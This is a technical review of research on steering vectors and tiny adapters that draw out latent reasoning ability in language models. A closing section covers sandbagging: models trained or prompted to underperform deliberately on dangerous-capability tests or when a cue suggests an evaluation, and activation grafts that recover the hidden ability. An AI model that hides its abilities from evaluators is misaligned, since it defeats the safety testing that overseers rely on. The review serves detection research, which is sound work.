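The final version removes the selection step. Venhoff and colleagues now compare the token that each model considers most probable. If the two agree, the hybrid writes that token without steering. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the reasoning model's current behaviour c, and the hybrid adds that behaviour's vector to the base model's activation h:

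h + α(h, c)·V_c

A small network calculates the steering strength α from the base model's own activation. The reasoning model still determines when to steer and towards which behaviour, but it no longer selects the token. The general bias vector is also removed.

Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors and the strength network together on solutions that the reasoning model wrote to 9,794 questions. They trained only on the positions where the base model would have written a different token. They ran the training three times for each pair of models and kept the set of vectors that worked best on separate questions.

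Four of the nine pairs use Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which their developers trained from Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning alone. Another four use distilled DeepSeek models, and the ninth uses QwQ-32B, which had supervised training on reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy on MATH-500, and the last column gives recovery on 1,000 other problems from the MATH dataset.

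| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery, MATH-500 | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, other MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −3% | −9% |
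| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% | 16% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. For the others, the paper reports 11%, which matches the average across QwQ and the four distilled models. Without QwQ, the average is about 8%.

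On MATH-500, the share of the gap between the base model and QwQ that the hybrid recovered fell from 91% in the October version to 14%. This is partly because the gap widened as QwQ's score rose from 86.4% to 98.3%. But the hybrid's gain over the base model also fell, from 21 points to 5.4. A 21-point gain would have recovered 56% of the wider gap.

The most likely cause seems to be the loss of the selection step, since QwQ can no longer choose among candidate tokens. Losing the bias vector is a less likely cause, because each behaviour vector could learn whatever the bias vector had captured. But the researchers also changed how they trained the vectors and when they applied them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. At the least, the October result for QwQ is no longer good evidence that Qwen2.5-32B already had most of QwQ's reasoning ability.

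An earlier abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five models trained with reinforcement learning, presumably including QwQ, and reported much higher recovery for them than for the four distilled models. The final version puts QwQ in its own category, which fairly describes its training. But the division between the two groups is less secure because QwQ, the most borderline model, changed category between versions.

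Some of the reasoning models' scores also look too high. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 93.4% on MATH-500 with a stated limit of 2,048 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues measured 60.8% for this model with twice that limit, and Sheng and colleagues measured 82.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and agreed closely with human graders overall, but it may have graded responses that ran out of tokens too generously. The distilled models' low recovery does not depend on these high scores. If R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had scored 82.8%, the 1.5-billion-parameter hybrid would have recovered about 10% of its gap instead of 6%.

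### How much guidance remains?

The four ORZ results are now the best evidence that a base model can be steered to reason like the model trained from it. Venhoff and colleagues ran new ablations on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter pairs and averaged recovery over MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Condition | Gap recovery in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| Full hybrid | About 77% in both |
| A randomly chosen behaviour vector at each steered token | 20% to 28% |
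| Random directions of the same size | −28% to −13% |
| Random directions and random behaviours | −8% to −1% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B), 28% (32B) |

These controls do far worse than those in the October version, where random vectors still recovered 60% of the gap. The directions clearly matter. The first control is the most informative, because it uses real vectors at the usual positions and changes only which behaviour they induce. Random directions left the hybrids worse than the base model, so they were damaging the text. We can't tell from this how a harmless random edit would have done.

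Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs. They argue that so few interventions, with so few vectors, could not carry enough information to produce correct answers token by token. But this may still be possible. With 15 behaviours and 12% of tokens steered, the choices of behaviour and timing in the 32-billion-parameter pair could carry up to about 500 bits over a 500-token response, or roughly one bit per token, much the same as in the October version.

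The information is now harder to use. The reasoning model can push the base model towards doing a calculation, but it can't pick multiplication over addition from a list of candidates.

Steering happens only where the reasoning model and the base model disagree, and some of those disagreements are mistakes by the base model. Suppose the base model is about to write a plus sign where it should multiply. The disagreement triggers a calculation vector, which may disturb a close decision enough that the model writes the multiplication sign instead. If the vector were applied at random positions, it would miss that point. The drop in recovery with random positions is therefore consistent with the reasoning model identifying either when a behaviour is useful or where the base model is making an error.

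One of the paper's examples could be read either way. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong on its own. Guided by ORZ-32B, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17.

A vector could well have triggered the check, but 15 fixed vectors can't contain the right coefficients for this problem. The base model may have already learned them, since they come from a famous family of polynomials, or the guidance may have steered its output towards them one token at a time.

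### Does pretraining supply the "how" and later training the "when"?

Venhoff and colleagues now make this claim only for reinforcement learning. They argue that distillation teaches new reasoning behaviours or substantially changes existing ones. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it tends to strengthen what the model already does some of the time. Distillation trains a model on text from a different model, which may include steps that the model being trained would rarely produce.

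The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where all three reasoning models come from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, the hybrid reached 81.8% with ORZ as the guide, 66.4% with the distilled model and 66.3% with QwQ. The 1.5-billion-parameter comparison is less useful because the distilled model comes from a different base model specialised in mathematics.

The second piece of evidence is that the vectors learned to predict the ORZ models' text much better than the distilled models' text. This would also happen if the distilled models' writing style were further from the base model's. Distilled models fill their reasoning with remarks like "Hmm" and "Let me think", and a vector can fail to reproduce that style even if the base model has all the mathematical skill it needs.

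The guidance may also have been worse for the distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues reason that the autoencoders were about equally good for all the models, so the vectors must explain the difference. But the autoencoders were trained on whole sentences, and the hybrid applies them to single tokens. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, 82% of the steering went to restating the problem and 17% to remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Steering a model to restate the problem repeatedly is unlikely to help it much. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in how they trained the vectors could explain the low recovery, which makes the low recovery fairly weak evidence that distillation adds new skills.

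The case is stronger for reinforcement learning, but still incomplete. On the two MATH tests, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids did not recover 40% to 51% of the gap. This part might be skill that the training added, or ability in the base model that the method failed to reach.

The base models' scores may also understate what they can do. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step, but gave the base models a bare "answer the following question" prompt so that any extra reasoning would come from the vectors. Step-by-step instructions can raise accuracy by tens of points, so some of the gap probably comes from the prompt rather than the training. In the ORZ-1.5B pair, one of the most used vectors was for step-by-step planning, which a prompt can also encourage. Testing the base models with the reasoning models' prompt would show how much of the 76% remains.

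All four ORZ models also come from Qwen2.5, so the result may not extend to other base models. Steering can make the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflect on its work, but it did not make Llama 3.1 8B backtrack. Steering recovered nothing on average in the only Llama pair here, but that pair's reasoning model was distilled. Testing a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning alone would show whether the base model or the type of training matters more.

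Even if the claim is right, knowing when to use each reasoning step may be most of the skill. A student may know how to integrate by substitution and by parts and still fail an exam because they can't tell which one a problem needs. In the hybrid, the full reasoning model chooses the steps after reading everything written so far, so its choices probably involve more than a simple rule about timing.

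A natural next experiment is to replace the reasoning model with a small classifier that decides when to steer and which vector to use from the base model's activations alone, as the strength network already does for steering strength. The classifier could be trained on the reasoning model's choices for one set of problems, then tested without the reasoning model on another. If the hybrid still recovered about three-quarters of the gap, that recovery could not depend on information from the reasoning model about the new problems. If it recovered far less, the lost performance would have depended on decisions the classifier could not make from the base model's activations.

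## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning fits in a steering vector?

Researchers can also train steering vectors by reinforcement learning. After training, the same vectors are added at every token of every problem, and no reasoning model decides when or how to steer. If the steered base model then scores as well as a fully trained one, hints from a stronger model can't be the reason. Sinii and colleagues got this result in most of the models they tried, but a good part of the gain depends on the prompt, the decoding method and even the first word of the response.

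### Training only the vectors

Sinii and colleagues kept the weights frozen and started the vector after every layer at zero, so training began from the unmodified model. Each attempt at a problem earns a reward r of 1 if it has the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. Training makes the attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = r − (average reward over all attempts at that problem)

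If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the vectors. Therefore, only problems that the model already solves some of the time can change the vectors.

For comparison, they also trained all the weights with the same procedure. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

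| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

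In six of the seven models, the vectors scored within about a point of full training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this took training 245,000 parameters instead of 14.7 billion. The exception was the base Llama model, where the vectors fell short on all three larger tests, so noise from the smaller tests is unlikely to explain the gap.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image generation. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning on a frozen image model produced larger gains than reward-training the weights did in two other versions of the model. People preferred the steered images to those from the original model 60% to 65% of the time.

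### What the untrained score measures

Qwen2.5-1.5B's untrained score of 0.3% is far too low to reflect its mathematical ability. On MATH-500, Sinii and colleagues measured 0.9%, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 39.1% for the same base model, using a different prompt and grading the answers with a language model instead of a program. The vectors raised the score from 0.9% to 57.5%. If the model could already reach about 39% under other conditions, roughly two-thirds of that 56.6-point gain came from producing answers that the program accepted.

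The decoding method also changes the baseline. Sinii and colleagues used greedy decoding for the untrained models but sampled from the trained ones. Sampling usually hurts an untrained model more than a trained one, because it sometimes picks an improbable token that derails the solution. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token solution has a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of avoiding such a token. Reducing the risk per token to 1 in 10,000 raises this to 90%, without making the model any better at mathematics.

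*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up study by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of baseline. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same six tests.

| Condition | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% | 11.7% |
| Vectors only | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The steering scores under greedy and sampled decoding are identical on every test, including the error margins, so the 25.8% for greedy decoding is probably a copy of the sampled result. With that figure, the share of the gap that steering recovers depends considerably on the baseline.

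| Untrained score | Full-training score | Gain from vectors | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% (sampled) | 26.4% (sampled) | 14.1 points | 96% |
| 21.5% (greedy) | 26.4% (sampled) | 4.3 points | 88% |
| 21.5% (greedy) | 28.4% (greedy) | 4.3 points | 62% |

Switching the untrained model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its score by 9.8 points, so the vectors can account for only 4.3 of the 14.1 points gained.

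The comparison is cleaner for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its steered scores do differ between sampling and greedy decoding. The vectors recovered 97% of the gap with sampling and 84% with greedy decoding. Most of the shortfall under greedy decoding came from the three smallest tests, which have 30 or 40 problems each. On the other three, full training scored only about a point higher.

Steering vectors improved the base model Qwen2.5-7B about as much as its developers' instruction tuning did. With sampling, the base model averaged 12.0% without vectors and 36.4% with them. The instruction-tuned version scored 35.8% without vectors, and training vectors for it added only 3.1 points.

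### A gain from one opening word

To find out what the vectors do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer. The last layer is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes the result. Each token's score is the dot product of its output vector u_t with the final activation h. Leaving aside a normalisation step, adding a steering vector s gives

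u_t·(h + s) = u_t·h + u_t·s

The second term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, the same everywhere in the response. A bonus matters mainly where the token was already plausible. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a 10% probability to 45% but a 0.01% probability only to 0.07%.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector made the word "To" more likely, mainly as the first token of the response, where it could begin a sentence such as "To find the area, we first...". Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points with both decoding methods, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

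Under greedy decoding, full training raised this model's accuracy by 21.2 points, so adding the single word "To" to the prompt produced about half of the gain. This suggests that an opening word can account for much of the gain from training. He et al.'s edit to Llama 3.1 8B similarly made "Let" the most likely opening word, but they did not test adding the word by itself.

The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last-layer vector mainly made "Step" more likely at the start of the response and raised accuracy with sampling from 11.7% to 14.7%. With greedy decoding, the vector made almost no difference, but adding "Step" to the prompt still helped. The researchers suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, since it stays active after the first one.

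The same opening words appeared with vectors trained on a second dataset, so the finding does not depend on one set of problems.

### What vectors at earlier layers add

Choosing a better opening word cannot account for the whole gain. The table shows the results for a single vector at three layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Position of the vector | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 24.8% |
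| Last layer | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| Second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Layer 16 of 28 | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| Every layer | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| All weights trained instead | 43.8% | 46.0% |

With greedy decoding, the vector at layer 16 did slightly better than the full set of 28 vectors. It was the best of 28 single-layer vectors on the same tests, so its score is probably a little inflated. Still, this one vector of 3,584 numbers recovered about 90% of the gap. With sampling, no single vector matched the full set. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues suggest that one vector can activate the right mechanism without concentrating the model's next-token probabilities enough for sampling to work well.

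The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer, with attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. The researchers added the vector at different points in this layer to see which parts contributed to its gain. When the vector skipped the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention heads, it kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that much of the gain depends on the MLP.

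The rest of the gain came through an attention head, but not by changing which tokens the head attends to. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to a token with value x and 30% to one with value y. Adding s to both values gives

0.7(x + s) + 0.3(y + s) = 0.7x + 0.3y + s

The attention weights always add up to 1, so the head passes on the same constant whatever it attends to. This amounts to adding another fixed vector just before the MLP. A vector trained directly at that point reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original 36.9%.

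Besides "To", the vector makes words about working through a problem more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", as well as new lines and the Python comment symbol. The researchers suggest that this may make the model less likely to end its answer too early. In Llama, most of the gain also remained when the vector bypassed attention, but the researchers could not trace the rest to a single attention head.

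Steering vectors in the middle layers gave the largest gains, and how they work is still unclear. Vectors from all layers before the last shifted the activations at the end of the network in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. These shifts had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the shift from the last-layer vector, so the earlier vectors probably do more than promote an opening word.

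A vector's direction matters at these layers. The researchers trained more vectors at two middle layers, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell with each new vector.

### Moving the vectors to a related model

If the vectors draw on abilities from pretraining, they should also work in other models that share that pretraining. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tested this by training a set of vectors in one model and adding them to another of the same size and family. The table shows some of their results, all measured on sampled outputs.

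| Vectors trained on | Added to | No vectors | With these vectors | With its own vectors | Share of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 15.8% | 42.8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tag prompt | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% | 74% |
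| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, box prompt | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% | −1% |

Most of the transfers the researchers tried helped at least somewhat, which suggests that further training leaves many of the useful directions in place. But the two Llama rows use the same vectors and the same model, and differ only in the prompt. The tag prompt, which they had used to train the vectors, instructs the model to put its reasoning and answer between tags. The box prompt instructs it to reason step by step and box its answer.

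The vectors gained 13.7 points with the first prompt and nothing with the second. A general improvement in mathematical reasoning should persist when the instructions change, so these vectors probably help the model mainly with the prompt they were trained on. The Qwen models all used the box prompt, so it's unclear how much of their transfer depends on that prompt.

### Thirteen numbers in the weights

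In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the trained correction far smaller still. Their method, TinyLoRA, edits the model's weights rather than adding a steering vector, but it addresses the same question of how large a change reinforcement learning has to make to a model.

It builds on LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds a compact correction to each weight matrix W. Even the smallest LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. TinyLoRA reduces this in three steps:

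1. It finds the two directions along which W has its strongest effect, and allows changes only along those. A 2×2 matrix R, which has four numbers, then describes the change to W.
2. It writes R as v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + ..., where each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on.
3. It shares these numbers across many weight matrices, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

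The full change is ΔW = UΣRVᵀ, where U, Σ and V come from W itself. The method adds ΔW·x to the output for an activation x, so the shift depends on x, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift every time. The edit is therefore more flexible than a count of 13 numbers suggests, because each number controls a large pattern that already exists in the weights and whose effect varies with the problem.

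Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. It reached 95% with 120 numbers. Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests.

| Numbers trained | Average accuracy | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
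| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in another, where they took the baseline from earlier research. The 13 numbers add 15 points to the first score but only about three to the second. The rise on MATH-500, from 64.6% to 74.6%, is more impressive, although that baseline also comes from the earlier research.

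Supervised training, in which the model learns by imitating written solutions, did much worse with so few trained numbers. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that it needed 100 to 1,000 times more trained numbers to match reinforcement learning.

They suggest that imitation wastes the adapter's capacity. A written solution contains many arbitrary choices of wording, and supervised training fits the adapter to all of them. A reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and over many attempts the training effects of choices that don't change correctness tend to cancel out.

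But who wrote the training text may matter as much as the reward. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own solutions, while in supervised training it learns from solutions someone else wrote. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a small adapter with a teacher that scored every token of the model's own attempts. On mathematics, rewards during training were 10% higher than with reinforcement learning on the same kind of adapter. Detailed supervision can evidently fit in a small adapter when the model being trained writes the text.

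### When is a small correction evidence of latent ability?

Thirteen numbers cannot contain a method for solving school mathematics problems, so most of the method must already be in the weights. Morris and colleagues similarly propose that the model already has the knowledge and training changes only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. However, a small correction is evidence of latent ability only if it also works on new problems. At about ten bits per whole-number answer, the 208 bits in those thirteen numbers could store the answers to 20 training problems. A tiny adapter could therefore score perfectly on those 20 problems just by storing their answers, and its score would not be evidence of the model's ability.

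Zhu, Alur and Kang turned this reasoning into a guarantee. An adapter that takes C bits to write down can be only one of about 2^C possible adapters. If C is small and the number of training problems m is large, it's very unlikely that any of them would do well on the training problems by luck alone. With 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least the training accuracy minus a penalty of roughly

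√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

They first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with rewards, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it and rounded each of its 3,984 numbers to one of five values. For mathematics, the result took up 7,726 bits, and there were 456,285 training problems:

√(7,726 × 0.693 / 912,570) ≈ 0.077

The penalty is therefore about 7.7 percentage points, and smaller corrections raise it to about 11. The large adapter uses roughly 15,000 times as many bits, which would make the penalty more than 900 points and the guarantee meaningless.

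The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Zhu, Alur and Kang conclude that training gave the model new capabilities. But the guarantee shows only that the gain carries over to new problems, and an ability already in the weights would carry over just as well.

Part of the gain could also come from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored only about 5% on database queries, where even a correct query scores zero if it isn't between particular tags. The adapter trained on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge to 25.9 points above the untrained model's score. Better reasoning may explain some of this, but the mathematics and general knowledge tasks also both require a boxed answer.

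Even a short correction can teach a model something new. The rule "a ⊕ b means 2a + b" fits in a few bytes, and a model that learns it can solve an unlimited number of problems that it couldn't before. Nearly all of the competence is latent, because the model could already multiply and add, but the rule is new. Quantifying the new part requires information-based measures of elicitation.

### Are the gains specific to Qwen?

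Five of the seven models in the first steering study were Qwen models, as was the one Zhu, Alur and Kang used. Qwen models also respond unusually well to small corrections. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters.

Qwen models may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. Earlier studies found that Qwen's mathematics scores improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), this happens mainly because the models memorised problems from tests such as MATH-500. On a new test without this contamination, only rewards for correct answers gave consistent gains. A steering vector that helped a model recall memorised answers would be eliciting latent knowledge rather than reasoning.

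Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the gain. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), models rewarded only for the format and length of their answers also improved on tests released in 2025, after Qwen2.5, so those improvements can't come from memorised test answers. They also show again how much format and length contribute.

The steering results include one such test, AIME 2025. The vectors raised accuracy from 3.3% to 15.4% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 3.3% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 6.7% to 7.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained scores are rough, since 3.3% is one correct answer out of 30, but the first two gains are still large enough to suggest that the vectors can improve performance on unfamiliar problems.

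Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining included more mathematics, giving the models more latent ability for a small correction to bring out. Llama's results fit this explanation. Even after all its weights were trained, the base Llama model remained far behind the Qwen models, and the instruction-tuned version gained little over greedy decoding.

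## Can steering recover an ability that a model is hiding?

When a steering vector raises a model's score, researchers often can't tell whether the model already had the ability. They can remove most of that doubt by hiding an ability themselves. They measure the model's score on a test, make the model do badly, then check whether steering restores the score. Any recovery up to the original score almost certainly comes from an ability that was already in the weights.

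Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model that deliberately underperforms on such a test is sandbagging, and would look safer than it is. Nobody knows the true ability of a model that sandbags on its own, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they have made to sandbag.

### How researchers hide an ability

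The simplest way to make a model hide an ability is to tell it to answer wrongly. This doesn't change the weights, so the model must still have the ability, but a different prompt may be enough to recover it.

A password lock is harder to undo. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models on good answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to do mathematics about as badly as Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. The password gives no hints about the problems, so the model's score with it shows what the same weights can do.

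| Model organism | How researchers make it | When it performs well |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | They instruct it to answer wrongly | Without the instruction |
| Password-locked | They train it on good answers with a password and bad answers without | With the password |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | They reward wrong answers when the prompt suggests a test | When nothing suggests a test |
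| Circuit-broken | They train a password-locked model further, so that its activations also change when the password is absent | With the password |

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not steering, on their locked models. On tasks with long written answers, including competition mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on examples from one subject also restored performance in others, which suggests that fine-tuning removed the lock rather than teaching each subject again.

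Greenblatt and colleagues' models give bad answers by imitating a weaker model, while many later models learn to pick a wrong option. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 2% must be identifying the right answer in order to avoid it. Imitating a weaker model doesn't produce this evidence of hidden ability.

### The early verdict against steering

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked and circuit-broken models. According to Le and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but steering could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

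Their steering method added a vector to the activations instead of setting them to a target, which can have quite different effects.

The ranking of the other methods also depends on the details. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tried several of them on four Mistral models of the same design as Hofstätter and colleagues'. In a prefill, the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, which commit it to giving the correct answer. The table shows accuracy.

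| Method | Locked base model | Locked instruction-tuned model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

On the locked models, a few words of prompting did far better than fine-tuning, probably because there was too little training data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four examples in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. So fine-tuning is a strong method only with enough examples, and a simple prompt can unlock some password-locked models.

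### Setting the activation instead of pushing it

Le and colleagues revisited the question using reference grafts. They ran the model on about 40 pairs of prompts, one with the password and one without, and computed a difference-in-means vector at each layer from the activations at the last prompt token. During the test, they left out the password and set each token's coordinate along that vector to its average value in runs with the password.

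They did this at no more than five layers, adding one at a time the layer that brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the unlocked model's. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require runs in which the model performs honestly.

Tests of the method covered eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The grafts recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on school science questions that were not used to build them, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Each run had only 100 test questions, so differences of a few points between the two methods mean little.

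Random directions recovered at most 1% of the gap, and adding noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. The low starting scores also make the result more convincing. Qwen2.5-32B had a gap of 98 points, so it scored no more than 2% when locked. An edit that only stopped the model from avoiding the right answer would have left it guessing, which would have raised the score to about 25%, but the graft raised it by about 92 points.

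Two to five pairs of runs were enough to find a good direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found from two pairs recovered 97% of the gap, and one found from five pairs recovered 100%. For that comparison, Le and colleagues used the layers they had already chosen with the full set of runs. When they also chose the layers from the same few pairs, recovery levelled off at five pairs.

Le and colleagues also ran their method on the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% of the gap in the instruction-tuned Mistral model and 94% in the base one, so the earlier failure came from the steering method, not from unusually strong locks. It recovered only 44% in the released Gemma-2-9B but 99% in a Gemma-2-9B that Le and colleagues had locked themselves, so success depends on how the lock was trained as well as on the model.

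### Can the vector be supplying the answers?

The best evidence that these steering directions elicit knowledge is that they transfer between subjects. Le and colleagues locked Qwen2.5 models on pairs of datasets, built the direction from one dataset and tested it on the other. The datasets included school science and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Across four model sizes, directions built from a different dataset recovered 91% to 98% of the gap on average, about as much as directions built from the test dataset itself.

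Because a vector built from school science questions can't contain facts about dangerous pathogens, it can only change whether the model uses the facts it has. The direction recovered less in a model that Le and colleagues had locked separately, so part of each lock seems specific to its training run. Even there, it recovered 48% to 76%, far more than a random direction does.

Tan and colleagues built a graft without using any honest runs, which an auditor of a sandbagging model would not have. Their method, Activation Flow, takes a few questions with known answers and searches for a single vector that, when added at one layer, makes the correct option the most probable for every question. This vector gives the graft its direction and target.

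With 40 questions, the method raised average accuracy from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. On a second science test, which supplied none of the 40 questions, the method reached 68%, fine-tuning 73% and the honest models 79%.

This vector was fitted using the correct answers, so it could have stored something about them. That does happen when a vector is fitted to too few questions. In one locked Qwen model, a vector fitted to a single question made the model answer 65 of 100 new questions with the letter of that question's correct answer. The correct letters vary across 40 questions, so repeating one letter can't explain a score of 85%.

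Both kinds of graft need access to the model's activations. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with this access can already elicit hidden ability by fine-tuning. A graft's main advantages are that it takes little compute and shows where in the model the lock acts.

### Locks without a password

A password is an artificial switch that could make the difference between hiding and not hiding unusually easy to find. Le and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5-1.5B model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording of this cue during training and used new wordings in the test. The model scored 85% without a cue and 4% with one.

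Grafting recovered 99% of this gap, while a random direction recovered 10%. It also recovered 101% in Qwen3-4B and 95% in Llama-3.2-3B. These few results matter more than their number suggests, because a model that has learned to recognise tests from varied wording is probably a better stand-in for real sandbagging than one that depends on a password.

The results for prompted sandbagging look more mixed, with recovery of 24% to 100% in five models. But three of the five had gaps of 14 points or less, one of them just four points. In the two models with large gaps, the graft recovered 91% (Llama 3 8B) and 24% (Llama 2 7B). Llama 2 7B had less ability to recover, since it scored only 64% when answering honestly, but that alone would not explain its lower percentage.

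### Hidden coding ability

Code is a harder test because the model must write a whole program instead of choosing a letter. Le and colleagues trained models to solve short Python problems correctly when given a password, and to imitate a 1.1-billion-parameter model otherwise. They built the vector by averaging activations over the tokens of the solutions. They applied the graft at every token while the model wrote its program, and counted the program as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

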